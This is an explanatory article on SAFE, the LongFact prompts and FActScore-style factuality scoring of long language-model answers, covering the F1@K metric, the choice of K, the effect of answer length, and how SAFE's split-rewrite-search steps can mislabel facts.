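# SAFE, LongFact and the claim that search-using language models rate facts better than people

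## What was claimed in 2024, and the ideas needed to judge it

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, is a program for checking the factual accuracy of long answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It uses a language model to split an answer into short statements and check each one with Google Search. Google DeepMind released SAFE in March 2024 together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that ask for long factual answers. The accompanying paper, *Long-form factuality in large language models* by Wei and colleagues, compared SAFE's labels with those of human annotators and reported that SAFE did the work better and far more cheaply. Most of the ideas behind that comparison come from a 2023 study of machine-written biographies.

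### Grading a long answer

A biography is harder to grade than a one-fact answer, such as the capital of Australia, because it can mix true and false claims. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. Depending on the system, the average biography had 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 separate pieces of information. ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supports with information that it does not.

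If a grader must give such a text a single verdict, the strict rule is to fail any answer that contains an error, but then a biography with one wrong date scores the same as a fabrication. Min and colleagues give the example of two short biographies, one with two thirds of its content supported and the other with a tenth. Both score zero under the strict rule. Some earlier researchers had added a middle label for partial support, but Min and colleagues argue that annotators then have to decide for themselves how much support counts as partial, and may well disagree.

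Their own solution was to use a smaller unit, the individual fact (they call it an atomic fact), which is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. InstructGPT first divided each biography into such facts, and human annotators then corrected the result. The division is partly a matter of judgment. The annotators split the model's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Other annotators then checked each fact against a knowledge source, the body of text used to decide whether a fact passes, which here was the English Wikipedia.

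For example, a model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in various television shows, including three it named, and spelled out what the initials of one of them, ASAP, stand for. That sentence breaks down into eight individual facts. Wikipedia supported four of them: she has appeared in various television shows, she has appeared in ASAP, ASAP is a television show, and its initials stand for what the model wrote. It did not support her appearances in the other two programmes. The remaining two facts were that those two programmes are television shows. The annotators marked these as irrelevant because, as far as Wikipedia shows, she was never in either programme, so the facts don't matter to her biography.

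### The three labels and the score

Each individual fact gets one of three labels. *Supported* means the knowledge source backs it. *Not supported* means the source either contradicts it or has no evidence for it, so the label covers two quite different situations. *Irrelevant* means the fact does not belong in an answer to the prompt. Some facts are irrelevant because they elaborate on an earlier claim that failed, as with the two programmes. Others are about the wrong subject. When asked for a biography of John Estes, one system included a sentence about the actor William Estes, and all four facts in it were irrelevant whether or not they were true.

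Factual precision is the share of facts that pass:

**factual precision = supported facts ÷ all facts rated**

FActScore, the measure Min and colleagues proposed, is the average of this fraction over the prompts a model answers, excluding any it declines.

Here is a worked case, with an invented botanist and an invented encyclopedia article about her as the knowledge source.

| Individual fact in the answer | What the article contains | Label |
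|---|---|---|
| Ada Lindqvist was a botanist. | The same | Supported |
| She was born in Uppsala. | The same | Supported |
| She was born in 1871. | The same | Supported |
| She studied mosses. | The same | Supported |
| She taught at a girls' school. | The same | Supported |
| She wrote a handbook of mosses. | The same | Supported |
| The handbook came out in 1902. | The date 1904 | Not supported |
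| She won a royal medal. | Nothing about a medal | Not supported |
| She exchanged letters with a collector in Scotland. | Nothing about letters | Not supported |
| The royal medal is made of gold. | Nothing about a medal | Irrelevant |

Six of the ten facts are supported, so factual precision is 6/10, or 60%. FActScore counts this way, keeping irrelevant facts in the denominator, which lowers the score. Other raters drop irrelevant facts before dividing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a pipeline with the same steps as SAFE in which the score is the share of supported facts among those labelled either supported or not supported. By that rule, Lindqvist's biography scores 6/9, or 67%.

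The choice can matter much more than that. PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person in question, had a FActScore of 71.5%. Removing the irrelevant facts from the label percentages that Min and colleagues published, without changing any labels, raises its score to about 85%. The same calculation raises ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to about 65%.

Min and colleagues state the simplifying assumptions behind precision. They give every fact the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers precision no more than a wrong detail about a minor film. They also assume that whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there, and they would not apply the measure to nuanced or contested subjects.

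The score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. A model could score 100% by giving only one safe fact.

### "Supported" and "true"

The words "true" and "false" are deliberately left out of the labels. Min and colleagues measure whether a fact is supported by a source the reader has reason to trust, and they reject the idea of a single global truth to grade against. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines this more formally, counting a fact as supported by a knowledge source if at least one passage in that source supports it beyond debate, and as not supported otherwise. The source might be Wikipedia, Google Search or a collection of documents, so any statement of factual precision is incomplete unless it specifies which source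 the rater used.

A true fact can easily fail the test. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine-written biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed the film *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true and appears on Wikipedia's page about the film, but a rater who looks only at Flaherty's page won't find it there and has to label it not supported. Sometimes even the whole of Wikipedia is too narrow. Min and colleagues searched the entire web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which they confirmed through Google Books.

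A source can also support a claim that is false, though this happens less often in biographies. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer had the title "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", and many people credit him with inventing the metal detector, but according to Min and colleagues he only brought it to market. A rater who goes by the title will label "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" as supported, though one who knows the history may not. A single source can also be inconsistent. The text of one Wikipedia article gave 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table on the same page gave 2008.

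The gap is even wider in technical subjects. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) study long research reports written by AI systems. They object to checking a claim only against the article the report cites for it, because that article may contain the claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They want to know whether the scientific literature as a whole supports the claim, which takes much more work than finding a matching passage.

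In the Ada Lindqvist example, suppose an online archive holds her letters to Scotland. A rater using the encyclopedia article would label the claim that she wrote to Scotland "not supported". A rater using a search engine would find the archive and label the claim "supported", raising precision from 60% to 70%. The raters disagree, but each has correctly reported what their source contains. One of them is wrong only if the question is whether Lindqvist really wrote to Scotland. This matters for SAFE because it searches the web, while the human labels that Wei and colleagues compared with SAFE's came from the FActScore study and were based on Wikipedia.

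### The claim

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on 16,011 individual facts that human annotators had already labelled, according to The Decoder. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of them. The researchers then adjudicated a sample of 100 disagreements, meaning that they worked out which side was right. They judged SAFE right in 76 cases and the annotators right in 19. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper, at $0.19 an answer against $4, even though it used GPT-3.5, an older model than the GPT-4 that wrote the LongFact prompts. From these results the researchers concluded that "LLM agents can achieve superhuman rating performance", in a sentence quoted by VentureBeat. An LLM agent is a language model that takes actions, in this case web searches, to reach its answer.

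### Why the claim matters

Researchers have generally tested automatic raters by comparing them with people. Annotators and the program label the same sample, and researchers judge the program by how closely its labels match the annotators'. Min and colleagues tested their automatic version of FActScore this way in 2023. Their evidence that it worked was that its best variants came within two percentage points of the scores based on human labels. This method treats the human labels as correct by definition, so every disagreement counts as an error by the program.

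The 2024 claim reverses that. If a further check shows that the program was right in most of the disagreements, the human labels contain many errors that the program avoided, and agreement with them is no longer a good measure of quality. A better rater might agree with the annotators less. A different standard is then needed, and it is not obvious what it should be, because the people who would ordinarily supply it are the ones whose labels are in doubt.

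At least one large developer, OpenAI, has since published similar reasoning. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, describes a grading model with web access that looks for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff looked through the disagreements, concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers had, and took this as grounds for trusting it.

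Independent evidence suggests that human labels, even those from experts, can be unreliable, at least for difficult material. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports from their own fields, and hid among them some claims whose correct label was already known. Without assistance, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Huang and colleagues propose keeping the labels open to revision rather than removing people from the process. A program that disagrees with a label must submit its evidence, and an auditor, who may be a human expert, decides whether to change the label. These were hard scientific claims, unlike the birthplaces and film credits in FActScore, so the 60.8% figure does not transfer to the annotators SAFE was compared with.

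Automatic raters are also of practical interest because human grading takes so much work. A person has to check each of the dozens of facts in an answer against a source, and comparing models requires thousands of answers. Min and colleagues put the cost of human grading for the 6,500 biographies in their larger comparison at $26,000, and biographies are only one type of text. With an automatic rater that people can trust, a developer can grade every new version of a model on every subject that the rater's source covers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that FActScore, SAFE and a later, related method, VeriScore, have become the standard way to evaluate long answers.

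Training needs even more labels than evaluation. Reinforcement learning scores each answer a model produces and adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well, over many thousands of rounds. In mathematics or computer code, a program can often score an answer by checking the result or running the code. Long factual answers can't be checked this way, and Chen and colleagues point out that having people score them is too slow and expensive. They used an automatic rater for part of the score.

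SAFE itself has been used in this role. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method FactAlign, which sorts a model's answers into desirable and undesirable ones by whether their SAFE score exceeds the model's own average, then trains the model on the sorted answers. No annotator has to label the answers, so SAFE's ratings, both correct and incorrect, directly affect what the model learns to write.

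## The LongFact prompts and the F1@K score

SAFE's results depend partly on the questions that the models answered, which Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 write. According to *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), they prompted it for questions about a specific concept or object within a given topic. An object is a particular named thing, such as the Palace of Versailles, the Hindenburg disaster or the Fields Medal. A concept is a general idea, such as how vaccines produce immunity (an invented example). The topics range from music and world religions to virology, accounting and computer security, with an average of 60 prompts each.

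In *FACTALIGN*, which describes the training method of that name, Huang and Chen (2024) followed the same procedure to write new prompts, and they include their instructions. The model must ask a general question about a specific object, which may be a person, place, event, act or company. The object should be "very specific and niche" within its topic, and the question must not single out one aspect of it, such as its history, significance, impact or purpose.

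When Huang and Chen test a model, they follow Wei and colleagues in ending each prompt with a request for as many details and examples as possible. Answers to these prompts are very long. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 109 claims per answer, compared with 50 on the FActScore biographies, where the prompt is just "Tell me a bio of" and a name.

Later researchers often use only part of the set. *Explicit Working Memory* and Chen and colleagues both test on 250 object prompts that Wei and colleagues selected. A published LongFact score may therefore be based on about a ninth of the prompts and include no concept questions.

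### What the prompts leave out

Answers to a general question about a named thing consist mostly of names, dates, places and figures, which suit a rater that has to find each claim in a search result. Huang and Chen say they kept to object questions so that the automatic evaluation would be reliable, and Zhao and colleagues chose similar material because the answers contain few subjective or debatable claims. As a result, disputed questions hardly appear. A question about whether a minimum wage destroys jobs would fit poorly, and a rule against asking about significance or impact excludes the points on which informed people are most likely to disagree. A high LongFact score is therefore not evidence of how well a model handles contested subjects.

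The fixed list of prompts also becomes outdated, because LongFact is from March 2024 and has no questions about later events. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, describe an error that such questions can expose, in which a model trained on text up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since held the 2024 games. They count this as a failure of factuality but not as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data.

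Bang and colleagues' bigger worry about fixed test sets is leakage, because published test questions end up in the public web text that developers train models on. They therefore generate new questions from Wikipedia at each evaluation, including a long-answer task called LongWiki. LongFact is less exposed than most tests, since it has no answer key for a model to memorise, but a developer can still train on questions of the same kind. Huang and Chen trained a small model on prompts from 19 of the 38 topics. Before training, it scored about the same on both halves (62.0 and 61.4). Afterwards it scored 76.5 on the 19 training topics and 72.2 on the others, so most of the gain carried over to topics it hadn't trained on.

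The prompts also don't sound like real users' questions. *FactBench* (2024) criticises existing test sets as static and narrow, with questions written by language models or researchers. Its replacement uses prompts people typed to chatbots, but only those whose answers Google Search can verify, so many disputed questions are presumably excluded there too. *VeriFact* (2025) adds questions people posted on Reddit after January 2024, which brings in newer subjects and natural wording.

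*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) raises a different problem, that LongFact prompts often produce vague, generic answers. The researchers built LongFact++, a set about ten times as large. Most of it comes from 1,000 narrow seed topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions in varied forms on each. The rest are requests for biographies, the facts of landmark American court cases, and research overviews with references. The researchers wanted the prompts to be closer to real users' questions, though a language model still wrote most of the prompts.

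Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTORY*, object that existing prompt sets often lack human verification. They used models to develop their prompts and people to refine them, aiming for questions that seek facts, can be answered and are unambiguous. In human evaluations of six leading models, about 40% of the claims in answers to the *FACTORY* prompts were not factual, compared with 10% on other sets. When only 10% of claims fail, a test has little room to separate good models from very good ones. Chen and colleagues, in their work on training, give 40% as the share of claims that pass, not the share that fail, possibly because they test on a harder subset.

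Nobody can exactly repeat a rating that relies on the live web, because search results also change. *IUQ* (2026) avoids this problem by using only 50 LongFact prompts that have their own Wikipedia articles. The benchmark in *VeriFact* includes complete copies of the web pages that serve as evidence.

### The F1@K score

Wei and colleagues combined precision with a measure of how much an answer contains, and called the result F1@K. Let S be the number of supported facts in an answer, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported facts that would satisfy the reader. Then:

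**precision = S ÷ (S + N)**

**recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1**

**F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0**

The last line is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of two figures, so an answer needs both high precision and high recall to score well. An answer whose only fact is supported has perfect precision but scores 0.03 when K is 64. A model's overall score is the average of its answers' scores.

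*VERISCORE* (2024) and *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) give essentially this formula, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same harmonic mean. Huang and Chen give a different version, in which all claims count towards recall, supported or not, but their published scores fit the usual version better. They report a score of 0.616 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 52.4 claims at 89% precision. With K = 100, those figures give roughly 0.61 if only supported claims count towards recall and 0.66 if all of them do.

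Consider two answers to the same question. Answer A has 40 supported facts and 2 unsupported, and answer B has 90 and 20.

| | Precision | F1@30 | F1@64 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (40 supported, 2 unsupported) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Answer B (90 supported, 20 unsupported) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

At K = 30 both answers have full recall, so A scores higher because it is more precise. At K = 64, A's recall drops to 40/64, or 0.625, which lowers its score to 0.75, while B still has full recall and stays at 0.90. B overtakes A at K = 47. Only K has changed, and B still contains ten times as many unsupported claims as A.

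Wei and colleagues used LongFact to compare 13 models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and PaLM 2 families. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Ultra and a version of PaLM 2 scored highest, and that larger models generally did better. The ranking is now only of historical interest, but OpenAI was still using the prompts to test GPT-5 in 2025.

### Who should choose K

According to *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), Wei and colleagues set K at the median number of claims that a collection of models produced. *VERISCORE* does much the same, with a separate median for each subject area. The standard then depends on which other models are in the comparison. If several models that produce many claims are added, the median rises, and a concise answer scores lower even though it hasn't changed. In the example, raising K from 30 to 64 lowers answer A's score by 22 points, and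 it loses the lead. *Beyond Precision* calls this kind of target "inherently brittle", because the right number of facts depends on the question, the level of detail the user asked for and what the user needs to know.

*Precise Information Control* describes K as the number of supported facts beyond which the user doesn't care about getting more. The user does seem the right person to decide this, but one value for hundreds of prompts can't reflect what each user wants. Someone who has just come across the name Hendra virus may want five facts about it, while a student writing an essay may want fifty.

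The difficulty of choosing K goes away when the task fixes the content of the answer. In *Precise Information Control*, the model receives a list of claims to include, and K is the length of the list. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) tests answers against information on the British government's website and sets K to the number of facts in a reference answer. LongFact has no reference answers, so it offers no similar basis for choosing K.

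K also depends on how finely the rater splits text, since one rater might find 40 facts in a passage where another finds 60. People who checked the automatic splitting in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* found that it tended to be wordy. The same program splits both the reference answer and the model's answer, so the bias should largely cancel out. It doesn't cancel out in this way when K is a round number, such as the 100 that Huang and Chen use.

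### Whether the score rewards padding

F1@K rewards extra claims up to a point. As long as S is below K, the score simplifies to 2S ÷ (S + N + K). If the model adds a claim that has probability p of being supported, the top of the fraction grows by 2p on average and the bottom grows by 1, so the expected score rises whenever p is greater than half the current score. Answer A scores 0.75 at K = 64, so it gains from any extra claim with a better than 38% chance of being supported. Since the score can't exceed 1, a claim that is more likely to be supported than not always raises the expected score while S is below K.

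Once S has reached K, the test is much stricter, and a new claim raises the score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision. A model that aims for the best score should therefore keep going until it has about K supported facts and then stop. The score doesn't depend on whether those facts are useful to the reader, so the biography of Mary I that never explains how she came to the throne could reach full recall with details of her wardrobe. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* reports verbosity separately, as the number of claims in the answer minus K, because F1@K gives no credit for claims beyond K and so misses models' tendency to write too much.

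This effect appears in tests by Huang and Chen at K = 100. The small open model Olmo-7B-Instruct scored 75.4 although a third of its claims failed, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 61.6 with 11% of its claims failing. Olmo wrote 132 claims per answer, compared with 52 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Huang and Chen also trained models on the score. Their rater, modelled on SAFE but searching Wikipedia, marked a whole answer as desirable if its F1@100 exceeded 0.75. (The original paper gives this fixed cut-off, though Amatya and colleagues describe it as the model's own average.) After training, the small model Gemma 2B made 135 claims per answer, up from 67, and its precision rose slightly, from 77.4% to 79.6%. About 108 of those claims were supported, just past the 100 at which the score stops giving credit for more. The added claims were no worse than the earlier ones, so "padding" may be too harsh a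 word, but each answer now contained about 28 unsupported claims, up from 15.

### What length does to accuracy

Wei and colleagues had noticed that precision fell in longer outputs, but did not study this systematically. Zhao and colleagues did, mainly with GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of the people in the FActScore set and for descriptions of 140 things other than people. (They say the 140 come from LongFact-Concepts, but the examples they list, such as the Crab Nebula and the Boston Tea Party, are objects.) They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. They checked the responses with their own rater, which looks in Wikipedia first and then runs one Google search if needed.

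As the responses grew from 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% for the object descriptions and from 94.5% to 90.5% for the biographies. The share of unsupported claims rose by more than half in both cases, and the longer responses also contained far more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one.

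Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, using biographies:

- **Early errors lead to later ones.** They looked at whether an unsupported fact made the following facts more likely to fail. The correlation with the very next fact was only about 0.1, and beyond that it was close to zero. They also put errors into the opening sentence, for instance by changing a birth date, and had the model continue from there. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the text after it precision was 91.2%, slightly higher than the 90.8% without the added errors.
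- **The text already written gets in the way.** The model wrote a section on a person's early life or personal life, of anything from 100 to 500 words, and then 200 words on the person's career. Only the career section counted. Its precision stayed between 92% and 93% however long the first section was.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Here they compared 400 words on a single part of someone's life with 400 words divided between two parts, and combined the results so that each part contributed the same number of words. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when the model had to stay on one subject and 88.3% when it could cover both. Every pair of subjects showed a similar gap, between 2.3 and 2.9 points.

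Zhao and colleagues conclude that the third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, is the main one. Their experiments count strongly against the other two, but the evidence for exhaustion is more indirect because, as they acknowledge, they cannot see what the model knows. One of their examples also doesn't fit very well. The 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to 2009, but the 100-word version had dated it to 2010, so the model had not simply run out of knowledge.

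The rater may also account for some of the decline. Longer answers include more obscure facts, which are harder to find in a Wikipedia article or a handful of search results even when they are true. If the rater can't find support for them, measured precision would fall even if the model made no more mistakes. The human check of the rater covered 786 facts from biographies and did not break the results down by length, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the rater.

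Even if the whole decline is real, F1@K does little to reward brevity. On the same assumption that the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, about 90% of the claims GPT-4o added between 100 and 500 words were supported. That is well above the share needed for extra claims to raise the score, so a longer biography scores higher until it has K supported facts.

### Scoring the facts that matter

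Jafari and colleagues replace the target number with a list of specific facts. For each prompt, they retrieve documents, have a language model extract the facts in them, and merge the duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the subject, and the two ratings are combined into a weight. Recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the list. Omitting the succession from an answer about Mary I would therefore lower recall much more than omitting details of her wardrobe, which would have almost no weight.

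The test used 200 LongFact prompts, chosen to preserve the spread of topics, with Google Search as the source of documents. The unweighted results show that making more claims can add little coverage. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list and covered 44.4% of the facts, with 28.6% precision. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per listed fact and covered 42.6%, with 38.6% precision.

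The method has weaknesses too. Its lists for LongFact averaged only 7.4 facts, and a language model decides which of them matter. Its precision figures are also far below those from SAFE-style raters, at least partly because Jafari and colleagues check every claim against the documents they retrieved for the question instead of running a new search for each claim.

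## How SAFE rates an answer, step by step

SAFE takes a prompt and a model's answer, and returns the numbers of supported, not supported and irrelevant facts in the answer. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), which presents a later rater, SAFE makes each fact self-contained, checks whether it is relevant to the prompt and, if it is, searches Google several times for evidence. A language model does everything except the searching. DailyAI reported that this model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and according to *VERISCORE* the search results came through Serper, a paid service that lets programs query Google.

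The fact about Taylor Hackford in Lanny Flaherty's biography shows what each step is for. The splitter first writes it as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", without naming the film. The table shows what happens to this fact at each step, assuming every step works as intended.

| Step | Input | Operation | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | One sentence of the answer | The model lists the individual facts in it | "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" |
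| 2. Rewrite | One fact, with the answer as context | The model replaces vague references with names | "*The Devil's Advocate* was directed by Taylor Hackford" |
| 3. Check relevance | The rewritten fact and the prompt | The model judges whether the fact belongs in an answer | Relevant |
| 4. Search | The fact and any earlier results | The model writes a query and Google returns results, five times over | Up to 15 short extracts about the film and its director |
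| 5. Give a verdict | The fact and all the extracts | The model judges whether the extracts support the fact | Supported |

After the split, each relevant fact takes eight calls to the language model (one to rewrite it, one to check relevance, five to write queries and one for the verdict) and five searches. An answer with 100 relevant facts would need 800 calls and 500 searches. No step corrects an earlier one, so an early mistake carries through to the score.

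### Splitting the answer

SAFE splits an answer one sentence at a time, using a prompt taken almost unchanged from FActScore. According to *VERISCORE*, SAFE's developers added only a brief description of the task, which left the prompt focused on biographies. This focus matters little for Flaherty, because a sentence about an actor's films breaks down easily into names, titles and dates.

The splitter has more trouble with other kinds of writing. *VERISCORE* tested it on texts that included forum posts, stories and chatbot conversations, and it treated everything as a fact. It produced statements that no search could confirm or refute, like "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", and others too trivial or vague to be worth checking, like "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes". Trivial statements will usually pass and raise precision, while statements that nobody can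 check will usually fail and lower it, even though the model has made no mistake.

The splitter also produces facts that overlap. From one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, it extracted four facts, that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and eight of them pass, for a precision of 80%. If the splitter turns one of those eight into four overlapping facts that all pass, the count becomes 11 out of 13, or 85%, even though the answer is no more accurate.

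Three annotators compared two lists of claims for each of 120 texts, one from SAFE's splitter and one from VeriScore's, and picked the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and were hesitant in 19 of those. Even on biographies they clearly favoured VeriScore's. The test favours VeriScore, though, because its splitter is designed to produce the kind of list the annotators were asked to pick. To save time and money, the researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the unverifiable content.

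Some statements can't be split into smaller facts without losing part of their meaning. One example in *VERISCORE* is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A rater can check that he won and that he had such a reputation, but neither fact includes the claim that the win solidified the reputation.

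Splitting the whole answer at once has its own drawbacks. *VeriFact* describes an earlier system, Factcheck-GPT, that works this way. The facts it extracts mostly make sense on their own, but it often leaves out important ones. A newer system, VERIFY, also works on the whole answer, and its facts are more coherent but less finely divided.

### When true facts make a false paragraph

Checking facts one at a time can also miss errors in how they fit together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model. It gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970, but those dates belong to two different Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man in American football who died in 1970. Wikipedia has an article on each, so every fact in the biography passes and its FActScore is 100%, even though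 the man it describes never existed.

Their alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps before the checking. It groups all the facts that a reader with no prior knowledge would take to be about the same person, then finds the Wikipedia article that best matches the group. Each fact in the group counts as supported only if that article supports it. Under this rule, the score of a biography of John Hemming that combined three men of that name fell from 100% to 71%. A paragraph about two men called Joseph F. Smith kept its score of 87% because it made clear that they were different people.

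Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia subjects each, and had models write biographies from five retrieved passages that might be about different people with the same name. Human annotators then scored biographies from three of the models. Where the models had mixed people up, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore. This setup makes confusion likely, so the gap should be much smaller for people with unusual names.

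The study tested FActScore, not SAFE, but SAFE also checks each fact separately. SAFE might catch the Hanley error, depending on how it rewrites the facts. Google results could well support "Dick Hanley died in 1970", but SAFE should reject "The swimmer Dick Hanley died in 1970".

### Rewriting each fact

A web search for "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" could turn up any of the several films he has directed, so SAFE prompts the model once per fact to fill in the missing names. *VeriFact* credits this step with a significant reduction in incomplete facts. FActScore doesn't rewrite facts, and *VERISCORE* explains that FActScore can skip this step because it checks every fact against one article chosen in advance.

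If the model fills in the wrong film, the remaining steps check a claim that the biography never made. Even the right name can be ambiguous. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to check the statement "City of Men is a TV series", the annotators disagreed because a series and a film share the title. In other cases the answer itself doesn't contain the missing detail. One claim in the *VERISCORE* study was that a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019. The claim didn't identify the review, and all three annotators who checked it left it undecided.

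### Dropping irrelevant facts

The relevance check is meant to stop a model from earning credit for true statements that don't answer the prompt. Wei and colleagues justified it with the example of a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and mentions that the Nile is in Egypt. *VERISCORE* found nothing like this in the answers it examined, and neither did Zhao and colleagues. It was a more realistic worry in 2023, when PerplexityAI filled biographies with search results about other matters.

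The check also makes mistakes. SAFE removed 11% of the 211 claims it had extracted from five texts, or about 23 claims. *VERISCORE* counts 58% of those as relevant, so the filter wrongly discarded about 13 claims, or 6% of the total. The rest were tautologies or not claims at all, so removing them helped. Five texts are too few for a reliable error rate, and some of the cases are debatable. In an answer about the interiors of beautifully decorated castles, for example, SAFE dropped the statement that Castello Maniace in Sicily dates from 1232 to 1239. *VERISCORE* treats this as an error because the question also asked for examples of beautiful castles, but a construction date has little to do with decoration.

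SAFE counts a dropped fact as neither supported nor unsupported. Dropping a true fact therefore lowers recall if the answer has fewer than K supported facts, and dropping a false fact raises precision.

The Hackford fact is a borderline case, since a strict reader might say the name of a film's director doesn't belong in a biography of one of its actors. Its relevance also depends on other facts. If Flaherty had not been in *The Devil's Advocate*, the FActScore annotators would presumably have marked the director as irrelevant, as they did with the television programmes in Ylona Garcia's biography. SAFE could label the fact supported in that case, because it checks relevance before it searches and doesn't yet know whether Flaherty was in the film.

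*Confirmation bias* (2025) reran SAFE with another filter in front of it, which removes statements that a Google search can't verify. This deals with uncheckable statements more directly than a relevance check, which would let through "I am 1000% better" if it were relevant to the prompt.

### Searching for evidence

For each query, Google returns a list of pages, each with a snippet, the short extract of text under the link. SAFE keeps the snippets from the top three results. The model then uses the earlier results to write the next query, so that it can look for whatever is still missing. For the Hackford fact, it might begin with "who directed The Devil's Advocate" and go on to "Taylor Hackford films" (both invented here). One good snippet could settle the question, but SAFE runs a fixed number of searches however simple the claim, as Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *FIRE*.

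The later searches often return nothing new. Zhao and colleagues found many duplicate results, which in one case contributed to a wrong verdict. SAFE was checking the correct statement that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. At least three of the five searches returned the same snippet, which began "75 wins & 50 nominations" and then mentioned the Academy Awards. The 50 was evidently a total for all awards, but SAFE treated it as the number of Academy Award nominations and rejected the statement.

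Xie and colleagues noticed that models repeat their queries even when explicitly told to look for new information. They tried two remedies on 631 claims. A prompt asking for more varied queries didn't help. Ending the search as soon as two queries or results in a row were very similar cut spending on searches by about a third, with no loss of accuracy. Forcing the model to search at least twice for every claim made the results slightly worse, and they suggest this is because unnecessary searches bring in noise.

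Snippets can also leave out the relevant passage. SAFE rejected the statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays, although his Wikipedia article describes his theatre career over several paragraphs. The snippets gave his date of birth, his profession and some film titles. Some also contained Google's notice "Missing: career plays", which lists search terms that a page does not contain. Zhao and colleagues regard this notice as a distraction for the model. SAFE doesn't pass on page titles either. In the *City of God* case, one useful result had the title of the film's Wikipedia article and a snippet that gave the four nominations.

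SAFE keeps only the first three search results and discards others that are nearly as informative. For *VERISCORE*, annotators looked at up to ten results per claim and recorded which ones supported or contradicted it. The first result did so 35.6% of the time, the sixth to ninth between 27% and 29%, and the last only 13.3%. Reading further down one list might therefore help as much as writing another query.

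Huang and Chen replaced Google with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which their rater searched at most twice per fact. The rater's counts still correlated strongly with SAFE's, at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Correlated counts don't prove that the two raters passed the same facts, and the correlation was weaker for unsupported facts, which are the ones it is most important for a factuality test to catch.

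A more elaborate search loop doesn't remove the problem. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) have a model summarise the results of each search, identify what is still missing and use that to write the next query. They tested this on short questions and examined 100 cases in which the model's verdict differed from that of most human annotators. In 23, the model had misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing, and in another 15 the evidence was incomplete. Many of the questions came from a deliberately ambiguous set, which probably increased the number of misunderstandings.

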